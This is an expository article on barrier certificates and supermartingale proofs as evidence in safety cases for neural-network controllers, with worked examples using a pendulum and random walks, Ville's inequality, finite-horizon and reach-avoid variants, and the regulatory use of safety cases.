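# Barrier certificates and supermartingale proofs as evidence in safety cases for learned controllers

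## Learned controllers, random disturbances and safety cases

A barrier certificate is a function used to prove an upper limit on the probability that a system ever fails. It assigns a number to each state of the system, and the proof depends on how that number changes, on average, from one moment to the next. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given its history, is at most its present value. Barrier certificates belong to a wider family named after this property, supermartingale certificates. Interest in them has grown with machine learning. A neural network can now steer a drone or balance a robot, but a person can learn almost nothing from its weights about what it will do in a situation that never came up in training.

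Such a proof does not settle whether anyone should use the machine. In nuclear power, and more recently in driverless cars, the document that must justify its use is called a safety case. This is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

### A pendulum under a learned controller

A simple example of a control problem is a rod with a weight at its tip, standing upright on a motorized hinge. Without the motor, the rod falls over. Twenty times a second, a sensor measures the rod's angle and speed of rotation, and a computer sets the motor's torque and holds that torque until the next measurement. The rule that turns the measurement into a torque is called the controller, or policy. A control engineer could write this rule by hand, but for machines that are harder to control, the rule often comes from reinforcement learning,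 in which a training program runs a neural network in simulation, scores the outcome and adjusts the network's weights to raise the score.

A high average reward is weak evidence that a controller is safe. In *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) first train their controller with a reward of 1 for each step in a target region and a penalty of 1 for each step in the unsafe region. If a run lasts 1,000 steps, entering the unsafe region can lower its score by at most 2,000 points, so a controller that does this in one run out of 10,000 loses at most 0.2 points on average, out of a possible 1,000. Ordinary training noise hides a difference that small, though it may be the only difference between an acceptable controller and a dangerous one. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that most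 safety-aware reinforcement learning optimises expected reward and pursues a high probability of safety only empirically.

A proof needs the pendulum in mathematical form. Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the system obeys

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), with u(t) = π(x(t)).

Here x(t) is the state, the list of numbers that describes the system at step t. For the pendulum these are the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity v. The action u(t) is the torque, and π is the controller. The disturbance w(t) is a random influence outside the controller's command, such as a draught or a knock on the table, and each w(t) is a fresh, independent draw from one probability distribution d. The function f, the dynamics, gives the next state. With step length h, rod length l, mass m and gravity g, a simple version for the pendulum is

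v(t+1) = v(t) + h · [(g/l) · sin θ(t) + u(t)/(m·l²)] + w(t)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + h · v(t+1).

The controller, dynamics and disturbance together form the closed-loop system. The initial set X₀ contains the states from which the operator may start the machine, such as an angle within 3 degrees of upright with almost no rotation. The unsafe set X_u contains the states that count as failure, such as any angle beyond 30 degrees. Chatterjee and colleagues also require, as is common in control theory, that the state space is closed and bounded and that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs.

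A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and disturbances in one run. For a given starting state and controller, only the draws of w can make trajectories differ. The probability of an event, such as a fall, is then the probability of drawing disturbances that lead to it.

Each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones, so the future depends on the past only through the present state. This is the Markov property, and certificates rely on it so that a condition on a single step, if it holds at every relevant state, covers trajectories of any length. Real disturbances often violate this property. A gust of wind that pushes a drone at one step will probably still be blowing at the next. The usual fix is to add the wind speed to the state, which gives the proof one more dimension to cover. A network that keeps learning during use is harder to handle, because π itself then changes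 from step to step.

Much of the earlier work on learned certificates left out the disturbance w and assumed exact dynamics. Chatterjee and colleagues object that most models used in control are imperfect approximations inferred from observed data, and that a method should account for this uncertainty. Adding a random term accounts for only part of it. If the real motor is a tenth weaker than the modeled one, the dynamics f are wrong in the same direction at every step, so the error does not behave like independent noise.

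The horizon is the number of steps over which a guarantee holds. It may be finite, such as the 72,000 steps in an hour of balancing, or infinite. The choice matters because small risks accumulate over time. If the chance of a fall were one in a million at every step, whatever the state, the pendulum would have about a 7 percent chance of falling within an hour. It would almost certainly fall within a hundred hours, and over an infinite horizon it would fall with probability 1.

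In continuous time, a stochastic differential equation replaces the step-by-step rule. The condition on the certificate then limits the expected rate of change of the certificate's value instead of the expected change over one step.

With these pieces the safety question has an exact form. From every permitted starting state, how probable is it that the system ever enters the unsafe set? A certificate answers with an upper bound. For a required probability of safety p, it proves that

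P[x(t) ∈ X_u for some t ≥ 0, starting from x₀] ≤ 1 − p, for every x₀ in X₀.

This statement applies to every starting angle, so a controller that is safe from nearly all of them but fails from one narrow band does not satisfy it, however good its average. The bound may also be well above the true probability, which would make a sound controller look worse than it is. Other approaches include abstraction methods, which replace the continuous states with a finite set of cells and compute probabilities on those. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, these methods treat finite horizons, whereas the certificates in their survey cover infinite ones.

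### What a safety case contains

The bound is a statement about f, π, d and two sets, but an operator or a regulator wants to know whether this machine is safe enough to switch on in this building. Safety engineers connect the two with an explicit argument. According to the NASA report *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022), writing the argument down in structured form makes each claim traceable to its evidence and makes the case easier to review critically.

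A claim in a safety case is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the press is acceptably safe to operate in this plant". Evidence is the material that supports a claim, such as a test report, an analysis or an inspection record. The argument is the reasoning by which evidence supports lower claims and lower claims support higher ones. Context sets the scope of a claim, such as a particular design or site. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, and everything beneath it in the argument depends on it. Claims may also be numerical. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), summarizing a method called Assurance 2.0, give the example of a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. The bound from a barrier certificate has much the same form.

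Two graphical notations are commonly used for safety cases. The University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. It draws claims as rectangles called goals, reasoning steps as parallelograms called strategies, and references to evidence as circles called solutions, with separate symbols for context and assumptions. The British consultancy Adelard developed the other, Claims, Arguments, Evidence, which is named for its three elements. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* allows an author to omit the argument where the intended audience will follow the step without help. Readers will seldom be able to do this for a neural certificate, and a case that went straight from "verified certificate" to "safe machine" would omit the step that most needs inspection.

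The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) gives a small example in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The top claim is that an automated factory press is acceptably safe to operate within a named plant. Three items of context point to the documents that define the press, its operation and the plant. Two lines of argument support the claim. One covers the standards and regulations that apply to the press. The other covers the three identified operating hazards: the plunger may trap the operator's hands, the drive machinery may trap the hands, and the drive machinery may trap the upper body.

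The example then covers the danger that the drive machinery poses to the hands. A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and an inspection report supports the claim that the design gives adequate protection. A second claim, that the press will halt if someone tampers with the cage, still has no supporting evidence, and the diagram has a note that more explanation is needed.

A reviewer can see the unfinished branch and ask about it. A hazard that nobody thought of is easier to miss because it has no box in the diagram. An argument that covers all identified hazards establishes safety only if all credible hazards have been identified, which the standard elsewhere gives as its example of an assumption. SCSC states that the notation documents an argument but does not establish that the argument is true. When the evidence is too weak for a claim, SCSC advises authors to weaken the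 claim and then revise every higher claim that relied on it. If a certificate proves a failure probability of at most 5 percent but the case requires 0.1 percent, the author has to do this or find other evidence.

### Where safety cases are established practice

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). The automotive, healthcare and high-rise building industries have since adopted them, and developers of the most capable general AI models have begun to use the idea. In Britain, Licence Condition 23 requires a nuclear site's licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and another condition covers periodic review (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors). The regulator also expects a safety case to identify its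 own areas of optimism, uncertainty and weakness. For a learned controller, these would include any doubt about the model a proof relies on.

The practice now extends to driverless cars, which rely heavily on learned components. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as "built around a safety-case approach". A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts. The manufacturer does this with a documented case of claims, arguments and evidence, which an approval authority or a designated assessor reviews.

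The rules come as two instruments. One is a regulation under a 1958 agreement, and it binds the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. The other is a template under a 1998 agreement whose parties include the United States and China, and each country decides whether to adopt it. The binding regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice giving the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object.

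### Test results, proofs about a model, and monitoring in use

The driving rules also show what kind of evidence regulators are used to. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate sound design through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and must keep monitoring and reporting performance once the vehicles are in use. A certificate would add proof to testing and monitoring, and each of the three supports a different claim.

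Statistics can extend test results beyond the runs carried out. If the pendulum stays up in 3,000 independent runs, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that it falls in fewer than about one run in a thousand. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million runs without a fall. The inference also requires the starting states and disturbances in the tests to follow the same distribution as in later use. It bounds the probability of a fall averaged over those starting states and gives no assurance about the worst of them. Simulation makes millions of runs practical, but simulated runs use f and disturbances drawn from d, so a mistake in the model carries over into the result.

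Unlike any number of tests, a proof about a model covers every permitted starting state and every sequence of disturbances, weighted by its probability, and it can cover an infinite horizon. If the machine obeys f under the controller π and the disturbances follow d, then the probability of entering X_u is at most the stated figure, but the proof does not show that either condition holds. The pendulum's hinge may have friction that the equations above leave out, or the sensor may report the angle a few milliseconds late. Evidence on such points has to come from measurement, and the argument from a certificate to a safety claim needs a premise for each.

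Monitoring in use measures the actual machine in its actual surroundings, including any effects the modeller left out. The measurements are available only once the machine is running, and they cover only the states it happens to visit. Statistically, a year without a fall is one more test result. Monitoring can also check the conditions of a proof while the machine runs. After each step, the computer compares the measured state with the state that f predicts without any disturbance. For the pendulum, the difference in angular velocity is an estimate of w(t), and over some thousands of steps these estimates show whether d was a fair description of the disturbances. If the estimates are larger than d allows, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to this pendulum. SCSC advises reviewers to direct a challenge at the right part of a case, because an item of evidence can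 be valid while the inference from it fails. The part to challenge here is the assumption about disturbances, and the operator would have to obtain a new proof with a wider d or restrict where the pendulum may run.

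## How a supermartingale bounds the probability of failure

It is impossible to check every possible trajectory one by one over an infinite horizon. Barrier certificates avoid the need to do so by using a result about gambling that Jean Ville proved in his 1939 thesis.

Suppose a gambler has 8 euros and bets 3 of them on red at roulette. The wheel has 37 pockets, of which 18 are red, and a winning bet pays even money. The gambler's expected fortune after the spin is 8 + 3 · (18/37) − 3 · (19/37), or about 7.92 euros. This is a conditional expectation: the average of the next value over every way the game can continue, given what has happened so far. If M(t) is the fortune after t spins, the supermartingale condition is that, at every step,

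E[M(t+1) | history up to t] ≤ M(t).

Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, describes a supermartingale as the sequence of a gambler's fortunes in an unfair game. The gambler may choose each stake by any system based on past spins, but the expected fortune after the next bet is still no more than the current fortune, because every bet loses money on average. In a fair game the two are equal, and the process is called a martingale. In the 19th century "martingale" meant the betting system itself. According to Ruf, Larsson and colleagues (2023), in *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes*, Ville applied the word to the gambler's wealth instead.

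### Ville's inequality

Now let the gambler start with 1 euro, never borrow, and go home on reaching 100. If the probability of reaching 100 is q, the average final fortune is at least 100q, since successful evenings end with at least 100 euros and the others with at least nothing. Unfavourable bets cannot raise the average above the 1 euro at the start, so q is at most 1 in 100. Ville's inequality extends this to any supermartingale that is never negative. For a starting value M(0) and any level λ > 0,

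P[sup M(t) ≥ λ] ≤ M(0)/λ,

where sup M(t) is the least upper bound of M over the whole run.

The proof takes a few lines. Let τ be the first step at which M(t) ≥ λ, with τ infinite if that never happens, and freeze the process at τ. The frozen process is still a supermartingale, because it follows M before τ and does not change afterwards. After any number of steps N, therefore, E[M(min(N, τ))] ≤ M(0). In runs with τ ≤ N the frozen value is at least λ, and in all other runs it is at least 0. This gives

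λ · P[τ ≤ N] ≤ E[M(min(N, τ))] ≤ M(0).

Dividing by λ gives a bound that does not depend on N, so it still holds as N grows without limit. Applying the bound to levels just below λ covers the runs that approach λ without reaching it. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, also cuts the process off at N, which avoids assigning a value to the fortune "at infinity".

The proof uses nonnegativity to count each unsuccessful run as worth at least 0. Without nonnegativity, the result is false. A gambler with unlimited credit who starts with nothing, bets 1 euro at a fair table and doubles the stake after each loss will be 1 euro ahead after the first win, which eventually comes with probability 1.

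### The three barrier conditions

To apply the inequality to a machine, replace the fortune with a function B of the state that is large near danger and small far from it. In the notation of the pendulum, B is a barrier certificate if

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x,
2. B(x) ≥ 1 at every x in the unsafe set X_u,
3. E[B(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x) at every x outside X_u, where the expectation is over a disturbance w drawn from d.

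Start the system at x₀, and let τ be the first step at which the state is in X_u. Define M(t) = B(x(min(t, τ))), the value of B along the trajectory, frozen at the first failure. By condition 1, M is never negative. By condition 3 and the Markov property, it is a supermartingale. Any trajectory that enters X_u brings M to at least 1, by condition 2. Ville's inequality with λ = 1 then gives

P[x(t) ∈ X_u for some t ≥ 0] ≤ B(x₀).

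If B is at most 1 − p on the whole initial set X₀, the probability of failure is at most 1 − p from every starting state in X₀, which is the required safety guarantee. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) also states the result for a random starting state, where the bound is the average of B over the starting distribution.

A verifier can check condition 3 without simulating any trajectory, but in a continuous system the condition must hold at infinitely many safe states. A function can also meet all the conditions without giving a useful bound. The constant function B = 1 does so for any system, and it proves only that the probability of failure is at most 1.

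### A random walk with a known answer

Take a system whose state is a whole number. At each step it goes up by 1 with probability 0.4 and down by 1 with probability 0.6. It starts at 0, and reaching +10 counts as failure. Try B(x) = 1.5^(x−10), which is positive everywhere and equal to 1 at +10. Its expected value after one step is

0.4 · 1.5 · B(x) + 0.6 · B(x)/1.5 = 0.6 · B(x) + 0.4 · B(x) = B(x).

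Condition 3 holds with equality, so the probability of ever reaching +10 is at most 1.5^(−10), about 1.7 percent. The same function gives a bound for every other starting point. For example, the bound is 13 percent from +5 and 67 percent from +9.

The best base is 1.5. With 1.3, the expected value falls by about 2 percent at each step, so the function is a valid certificate, but the bound rises to 7.3 percent. With 1.6, the expected value rises by 1.5 percent at each step, so the function is not a valid certificate, and the 0.9 percent bound it would give is below the true probability. Kushner found the same pattern in a control problem with randomly timed measurements, where functions that grow faster give better bounds until they grow so fast that the condition usually fails.

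For this walk, 1.7 percent is also the exact probability of failure. In the lecture note *Proof of Ville's inequality*, Ramdas (2018) shows that the inequality can overestimate the true probability when the process jumps past λ instead of landing on it, or when its value does not fall to 0 in the runs that never fail. Neither happens here, because the walk moves one unit at a time and lands exactly on +10, where B is 1, and the runs that never fail drift downward forever, with B falling to 0.

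Now suppose the walk goes up by 2 with probability 1/7 and down by 1 with probability 6/7, and any state at or above +10 counts as failure. The function B(x) = 2^(x−10) meets condition 3 with equality and gives a bound of 0.098 percent from 0. The exact probability is lower, 0.078 percent, because some failing runs overshoot +10 by jumping from +9 to +11, where B is 2.

Abate and colleagues point out that the true probability of failure, taken as a function of the state, itself satisfies the conditions, so in principle the bound can be exact. But finding that function means already knowing the probability of failure, so in practice one has to search for a simpler function that lies above it.

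A certificate also cannot prove a bound below 1 for a system that is certain to fail eventually. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bounded safe set with Gaussian disturbances, which have no maximum size. If the knocks to the pendulum are Gaussian, every step has at least some fixed, possibly tiny, chance of a knock that throws the rod past 30 degrees, so no controller can keep it up for ever. An engineer must then either justify a limit on the size of the disturbances or bound the probability of failure only over a finite horizon.

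### Certificates that allow no failure

The first barrier certificates did not involve probabilities. Prajna's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* (2005), requires a function B that is at most 0 on the initial set, is greater than 0 on the unsafe set, and never rises along any trajectory under any permitted disturbance. The states where B = 0 then form a barrier that no trajectory from the initial set can cross, because B would have to rise above 0. Such a trajectory therefore never reaches the unsafe set.

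The random walk has no deterministic barrier certificate, because ten upward steps in a row take it to +10. This happens in only about one run in 10,000, but a deterministic certificate must rule it out completely. Prajna turned to probabilities because random inputs mostly have no hard limit, so a worst-case analysis usually classifies the system as unsafe. The probabilistic certificate allows B to rise in some runs as long as it does not rise on average, which means that some trajectories may fail.

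When a deterministic certificate exists, it excludes failure altogether and needs only the range of the disturbance. A probabilistic proof only bounds the probability of failure, yet it needs the disturbance's whole distribution d. The probability of a rare failure often depends most on extreme disturbances, for which there is the least data.

### Why the function is not itself a supermartingale

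Neustroev (2026), in *The Treachery of Certificates*, a seminar talk in Oxford, objects to the common practice of calling B a supermartingale. B is a fixed function that assigns one number to each state, while a supermartingale is a process in time. The process has four ingredients, which are the function, the dynamics, the information available at each moment, and a rule for when to stop. In the talk's abstract, Neustroev calls the confusion "a common slip, even among practitioners" and argues that a proof's soundness depends on getting this distinction right. The random walk shows what can go wrong with each ingredient.

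If the dynamics change so that the chance of an upward step is 0.45 instead of 0.40, the expected value of the same function, 1.5^(x−10), rises by about 4 percent at each step. The process is then no longer a supermartingale, and the true probability of reaching +10 is 13 percent.

The definition of a supermartingale refers to the whole history, so it matters whether past steps help predict later ones. Suppose a single draw at the start sets the direction of every step in a run, up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6. Over many runs, 40 percent of the moves at any given step are upward, as in the original walk. An engineer who estimated the odds for each step separately would notice no difference. But once the first step is known, so are all the others, and the probability of reaching +10 is 40 percent.

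The stopping rule is needed because condition 3 does not restrict what happens inside the unsafe set. If the walk is moved to +30 on reaching +10, for example, B rises to about 3,300. The unfrozen process B(x(t)) reaches that value in 1.7 percent of runs, whereas Ville's inequality, if it applied, would limit this to about 5 runs in a million. The inequality does not apply because the expected value of B jumps at +10, so a proof that used the unfrozen process would be invalid. Freezing the process at the first failure removes the jump and makes the proof valid. The bound on the probability of ever failing is correct even without freezing, because what happens after a failure does not change whether one occurred.

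Certificates for systems that must reach a target often require the expected decrease only until the system reaches it, so the conclusion can also be false if the process continues afterwards. Suppose the walk has a target at −5, and an operator puts it back to 0 each time it gets there. Condition 3 holds at every other safe state. If the process stops at −5 or +10, the proof is valid and shows that the probability of reaching +10 before −5 is at most 1.7 percent. The actual probability is 1.5 percent. If the process continues indefinitely, each round has a 1.5 percent chance of failure, and the walk reaches +10 with probability 1, after 66 rounds on average. The same problem arises for a delivery drone that returns for the next parcel. A certificate of this type covers one delivery, so a safety case for a year of deliveries has to add up the risks.

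The same function can be used with several valid stopping rules. The proof above stops at the first entry into X_u. Neustroev also considers stopping as soon as B reaches the level required on the unsafe set, here 1, which may happen earlier. This reduces the work of verification because the expected-decrease condition then has to hold only at states where B is below 1.

Prajna's version freezes the process when it leaves the modelled region, so the theorem bounds the probability that the frozen process enters the unsafe set. If a gust carries a drone out of the modelled airspace before it touches an obstacle, the drone counts as safe even if it hits one later. Cao and colleagues' conditions close this gap by requiring the certificate to be at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, so that leaving the safe set counts as a failure. A safety case reviewer would need to know which of these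 events the stated probability refers to.

A trained network may also take negative values, which breaks condition 1. Neustroev fixes this by adding a constant to the function, which is valid but loosens the bound. If the function's minimum is −0.01, adding 0.01 everywhere raises the level on the unsafe set from 1 to 1.01 and a starting value from 0.017 to 0.027, so the bound rises from 1.7 to 2.7 percent.

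### From Ville to automatic proofs

Ruf and colleagues recount that the American probabilist Joseph Doob read Ville's thesis, saw the importance of martingales and credited the inequality to Ville. Control theorists took up the inequality in the 1960s. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) traces the certificates back to a 1965 work by Kushner.

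Kushner started from the Lyapunov function, an older tool for proving that a system without noise settles down. Energy plays this role for a pendulum with friction. It keeps falling, so we can tell that the pendulum will come to rest without solving the equations of motion. For systems with noise, Kushner required only that the function V not rise on average. A system that starts at x then has a probability of at least 1 − V(x)/λ of staying forever in the region where V is below λ. This is the barrier bound for the case where the unsafe set is the region where V is at least λ. But Kushner offered no general procedure for finding V, and remarked that good functions are tailored to the system.

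In 2004, Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* followed that December with a probabilistic version. Prajna's thesis describes this version as the first computational method to give a verifiable upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe set. Earlier numerical methods had approximated that probability with no guarantee of accuracy. In 2007, Prajna, Jadbabaie and George Pappas combined the two versions in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*.

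This work was mostly in continuous time, with systems of the form dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dW, where f is now the average direction of motion, W is a continuous random motion and g sets its strength. Condition 3 becomes

(∂B/∂x) · f(x) + ½ · Tr(g(x)ᵀ · (∂²B/∂x²) · g(x)) ≤ 0.

The first term is the change in B along the average motion. The second term comes from the noise and depends on the curvature of B, with Tr denoting the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Where B curves upward, noise raises the average value of B even if the average motion is zero, so a certificate that passes the deterministic test may fail this one.

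To find B, Prajna assumed that the system and the certificate are polynomials and that polynomial inequalities describe the sets. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is never negative, so an optimisation program can search for coefficients that put every condition into this form while minimising the bound. The search is tractable because the certificates form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two certificates is also a certificate. The worst-case version handled a model of a NASA life support system with ten continuous variables and six modes. But a neural network is not generally a polynomial. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) note in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* that these methods cannot handle systems with trigonometric, exponential or piecewise functions, which include the building blocks of neural networks.

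Computer scientists arrived at similar functions by studying a basic question about programs that make random choices, which is whether a loop ever ends. *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) gives the example of a race in which a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare. In each pass through the loop, the tortoise moves 1 unit. The hare stays put with probability one half and otherwise jumps a random distance between 0 and 10 units. The loop ends when the hare is in front. It could run for ever, since the hare might never jump, but the tortoise's lead shrinks by 1.5 units per pass on average, which is enough to prove that the loop ends with probability 1.

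Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan call such a quantity a ranking supermartingale. It must have a lower bound and fall in expectation by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step. The proof again freezes the process, this time when the loop ends. It also bounds the average number of passes. The lead cannot drop below −9, so it can fall by at most 39 units, and at an average of 1.5 units per pass the loop takes no more than 26 passes on average.

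Giacobbe and colleagues give one definition that covers both barrier certificates, which bound the probability that something bad ever happens, and ranking supermartingales, which prove that something good eventually happens. They define a supermartingale certificate as a function of the state that satisfies a finite list of conditions. Each condition restricts either the function's value or its expected change on some set of states. The expected change must be at most zero for a barrier certificate and at most −ε for a ranking supermartingale.

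## Limited horizons, goals and the tightness of the bound

Like the pendulum under Gaussian disturbances, many good controllers are certain to fail eventually, so they have no useful certificate over an infinite horizon. In the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), for example, let w(t) be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and let |x| ≥ 2 count as failure. The factor 0.9 pulls the state back towards 0 at every step, but from every safe state the next disturbance has a chance of at least 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹ of causing failure, which makes failure certain over infinitely many steps.

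If the system starts at 0 and takes twenty steps a second, it would run for more than 200 million years before it was more likely than not to have failed. Assuming a limit on the disturbances would not help much here. If every disturbance stayed below 0.2 in magnitude, the state could never leave the range, but 0.2 is only two standard deviations, and a Gaussian disturbance exceeds that about once in 22 steps.

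*Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, by Steinhardt and Tedrake, starts from cases such as a small aircraft that steers by camera through a forest in a strong wind. It points out that when the dynamics are smooth, no supermartingale exists unless the noise vanishes at the point where the system settles. This is because, at the state where the certificate B is lowest, a disturbance can only move the system to states where B is at least as high, so the expected value of B rises unless B is constant, and a constant certificate proves nothing.

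### Letting the certificate rise

The remedy is to let the expected value rise by a small amount c ≥ 0 at each step:

E[B(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x) + c at every x outside X_u.

Steinhardt and Tedrake call such a function a c-martingale. The other two barrier conditions stay as they were, and so does most of the proof. Freeze the process at the first failure. Each step then adds at most c to the expected value, so after T steps the expected value of B is at most B(x₀) + cT. As before, this expected value is at least as large as the probability of failure, which gives

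P[x(t) ∈ X_u for some t ≤ T] ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

When c = 0, this is the earlier barrier bound. When c > 0, the bound grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds 1, which makes it vacuous because no probability can be greater than 1.

The example can use B(x) = x²/4, which equals 1 at |x| = 2. Its expected value after one step is (0.81x² + 0.01)/4, which is at most x²/4 + 0.0025, so c = 0.0025. From a start at 0, the probability of failure within 100 steps is therefore at most 0.25.

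The function B(x) = exp(5x² − 20) also equals 1 at |x| = 2. A standard formula for Gaussian expectations gives an expected next value of 1.054 · exp(4.5x² − 20). This exceeds B(x) most at x = 0, by 0.054 · e⁻²⁰, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The bound for 100 steps is then about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

The true probability is smaller still. At every step the state has a standard deviation below 0.23, so the edge of the range is more than 8.7 standard deviations away. Adding up the probabilities of being outside the range at each of the 100 steps gives less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

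| Certificate | B(0) | c | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x²/4 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| exp(5x² − 20) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| exp(8.6x² − 34.4) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| exp(9.5x² − 38) | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.11 | 11 (vacuous) |

All four rows give correctly proved bounds for the same system, over the same horizon and with the same assumed noise. The first two bounds differ by seven orders of magnitude only because they use different functions. If a safety case required a failure probability below one in a million, an engineer who had tried only the quadratic might redesign the controller unnecessarily. As with the random walk, a steeper function improves the bound only up to a point. The function in the last row is so steep that its expected value rises too much near the edge.

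Steinhardt and Tedrake search for certificates of the form exp(½xᵀSx) − 1, where x is now a vector and a computer program chooses the matrix S. They object to the polynomial certificates in Prajna's earlier work partly because polynomials grow too slowly to give strong guarantees. In one test, a pendulum must balance upright for an hour, or 360,000 steps, with failure at 30 degrees. They prove that the failure probability is below one in a thousand for a fairly large region of starting states. Using a linearized model, they estimate that the true probability near the upright position is about 10⁻¹⁰.

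They defend this gap of seven orders of magnitude by arguing that a roboticist mostly wants to know from which states the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time, and that the region they can verify is not much smaller than the real one. That is reasonable for a laboratory robot, but it does not help with a claim such as the 10⁻⁴ per demand in the earlier safety-case example.

Steinhardt and Tedrake's results are looser for a rimless wheel, a set of spokes that rolls down a slope and serves as a simple model of walking. The slope varies at random from step to step. A calculation on a grid puts the average time to failure at 643,600 impacts. The best certificate shows only that the wheel has at least an even chance of surviving 12,647 impacts, and it uses a Gaussian approximation of the true noise. With the true noise, the figure dropped to 50 impacts.

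### The exact probability and the sources of slack

The exact failure probability is the solution of a recursion. Let v_n(x) be the probability that the system, now at x, fails within n steps. For unsafe x it is always 1. For safe x, v₀(x) = 0, and

v_{n+1}(x) = E[v_n(f(x, π(x), w))].

This is dynamic programming, which solves a problem over many steps by working backwards from the last one. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) uses it to show that a certificate B satisfies v_n(x) ≤ B(x) + cn for every n. The inequality holds for n = 0 because B is at least 1 on the unsafe set and at least 0 elsewhere. If it holds for n, then at a safe state v_{n+1}(x) is at most E[B(next)] + cn, which is at most B(x) + c(n+1). At an unsafe state, it holds because B(x) is at least 1. A certificate therefore gives an upper estimate of the exact solution, and any slack in its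 inequalities can loosen the bound.

In the example, the quadratic certificate's bound is loose for two reasons. One is that the proof adds the constant c = 0.0025 at every step, wherever the system is, although the expected change in x²/4 is 0.0025 − 0.0475x², which is negative once |x| exceeds 0.23. Over 100 steps the constant adds up to 0.25, while the expected value of x²/4 is then about 0.013, so this accounts for a factor of 19.

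The shape of the function accounts for the rest, about thirteen orders of magnitude. At x = 1 the quadratic is 0.25, whereas the exact probability of failing within 100 steps from there is below 10⁻¹². The exact solution is almost 0 over most of the range and rises steeply near the edge. Because the noise is Gaussian, it rises roughly like the exponential of a quadratic, which is why the second certificate does so much better.

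Replacing 0.25 with 0.013 would be a mistake, because 0.013 bounds only the probability that the state is out of range at step 100. A run also fails if the state leaves the range at step 10, and by step 100 that state has probably drifted back. Chen and colleagues trace a third source of slack to the way earlier conditions prevent this error. Those conditions limit how far a proof may rely on the certificate's tendency to shrink, so that the bound can never fall below 1 at an unsafe state. Under them, the best bound that x²/4 can give is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 22 percent.

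Chen and colleagues replace the restriction with a direct requirement that the bound be at least 1 on the unsafe set. At a given state, the bound either rises or falls steadily as the number of remaining steps grows, so checking the first and last steps is enough. They tested this on a system that multiplies its state by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5. Its exact probability of failure within 50 steps is 23.21 percent. The new conditions gave tighter bounds than the standard ones on this system, but no improvement on a Gaussian random walk.

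For a system with one or two variables, a computer can carry out the recursion on a fine grid, so no certificate is needed. But the number of cells multiplies with every added variable. For a model of a heating system with seven rooms, Steinhardt and Tedrake estimated that an earlier grid method would take six to seven hours with only five cells per room temperature. One verification run of their certificate method took 17 seconds, though a full search needs several such runs.

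### Reaching a target before failing

Many machines only have to stay safe until they finish a job. For this case Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. Given a target set, an unsafe set and a required probability p < 1, it is a continuous function V of the state such that

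1. V(x) ≥ 0 at every state,
2. V(x) ≤ 1 on the initial set X₀,
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set X_u,
4. for some fixed ε > 0, the expected next value of V is at most V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

V differs from a barrier certificate B in its scale and in the added ε. Multiplying V by 1 − p removes the difference in scale, since (1 − p) · V is at most 1 − p on the initial set and at least 1 on the unsafe set, just like B. For p = 0.99, V has to rise from 1 to 100 before the system can fail, while B has to rise from 0.01 to 1.

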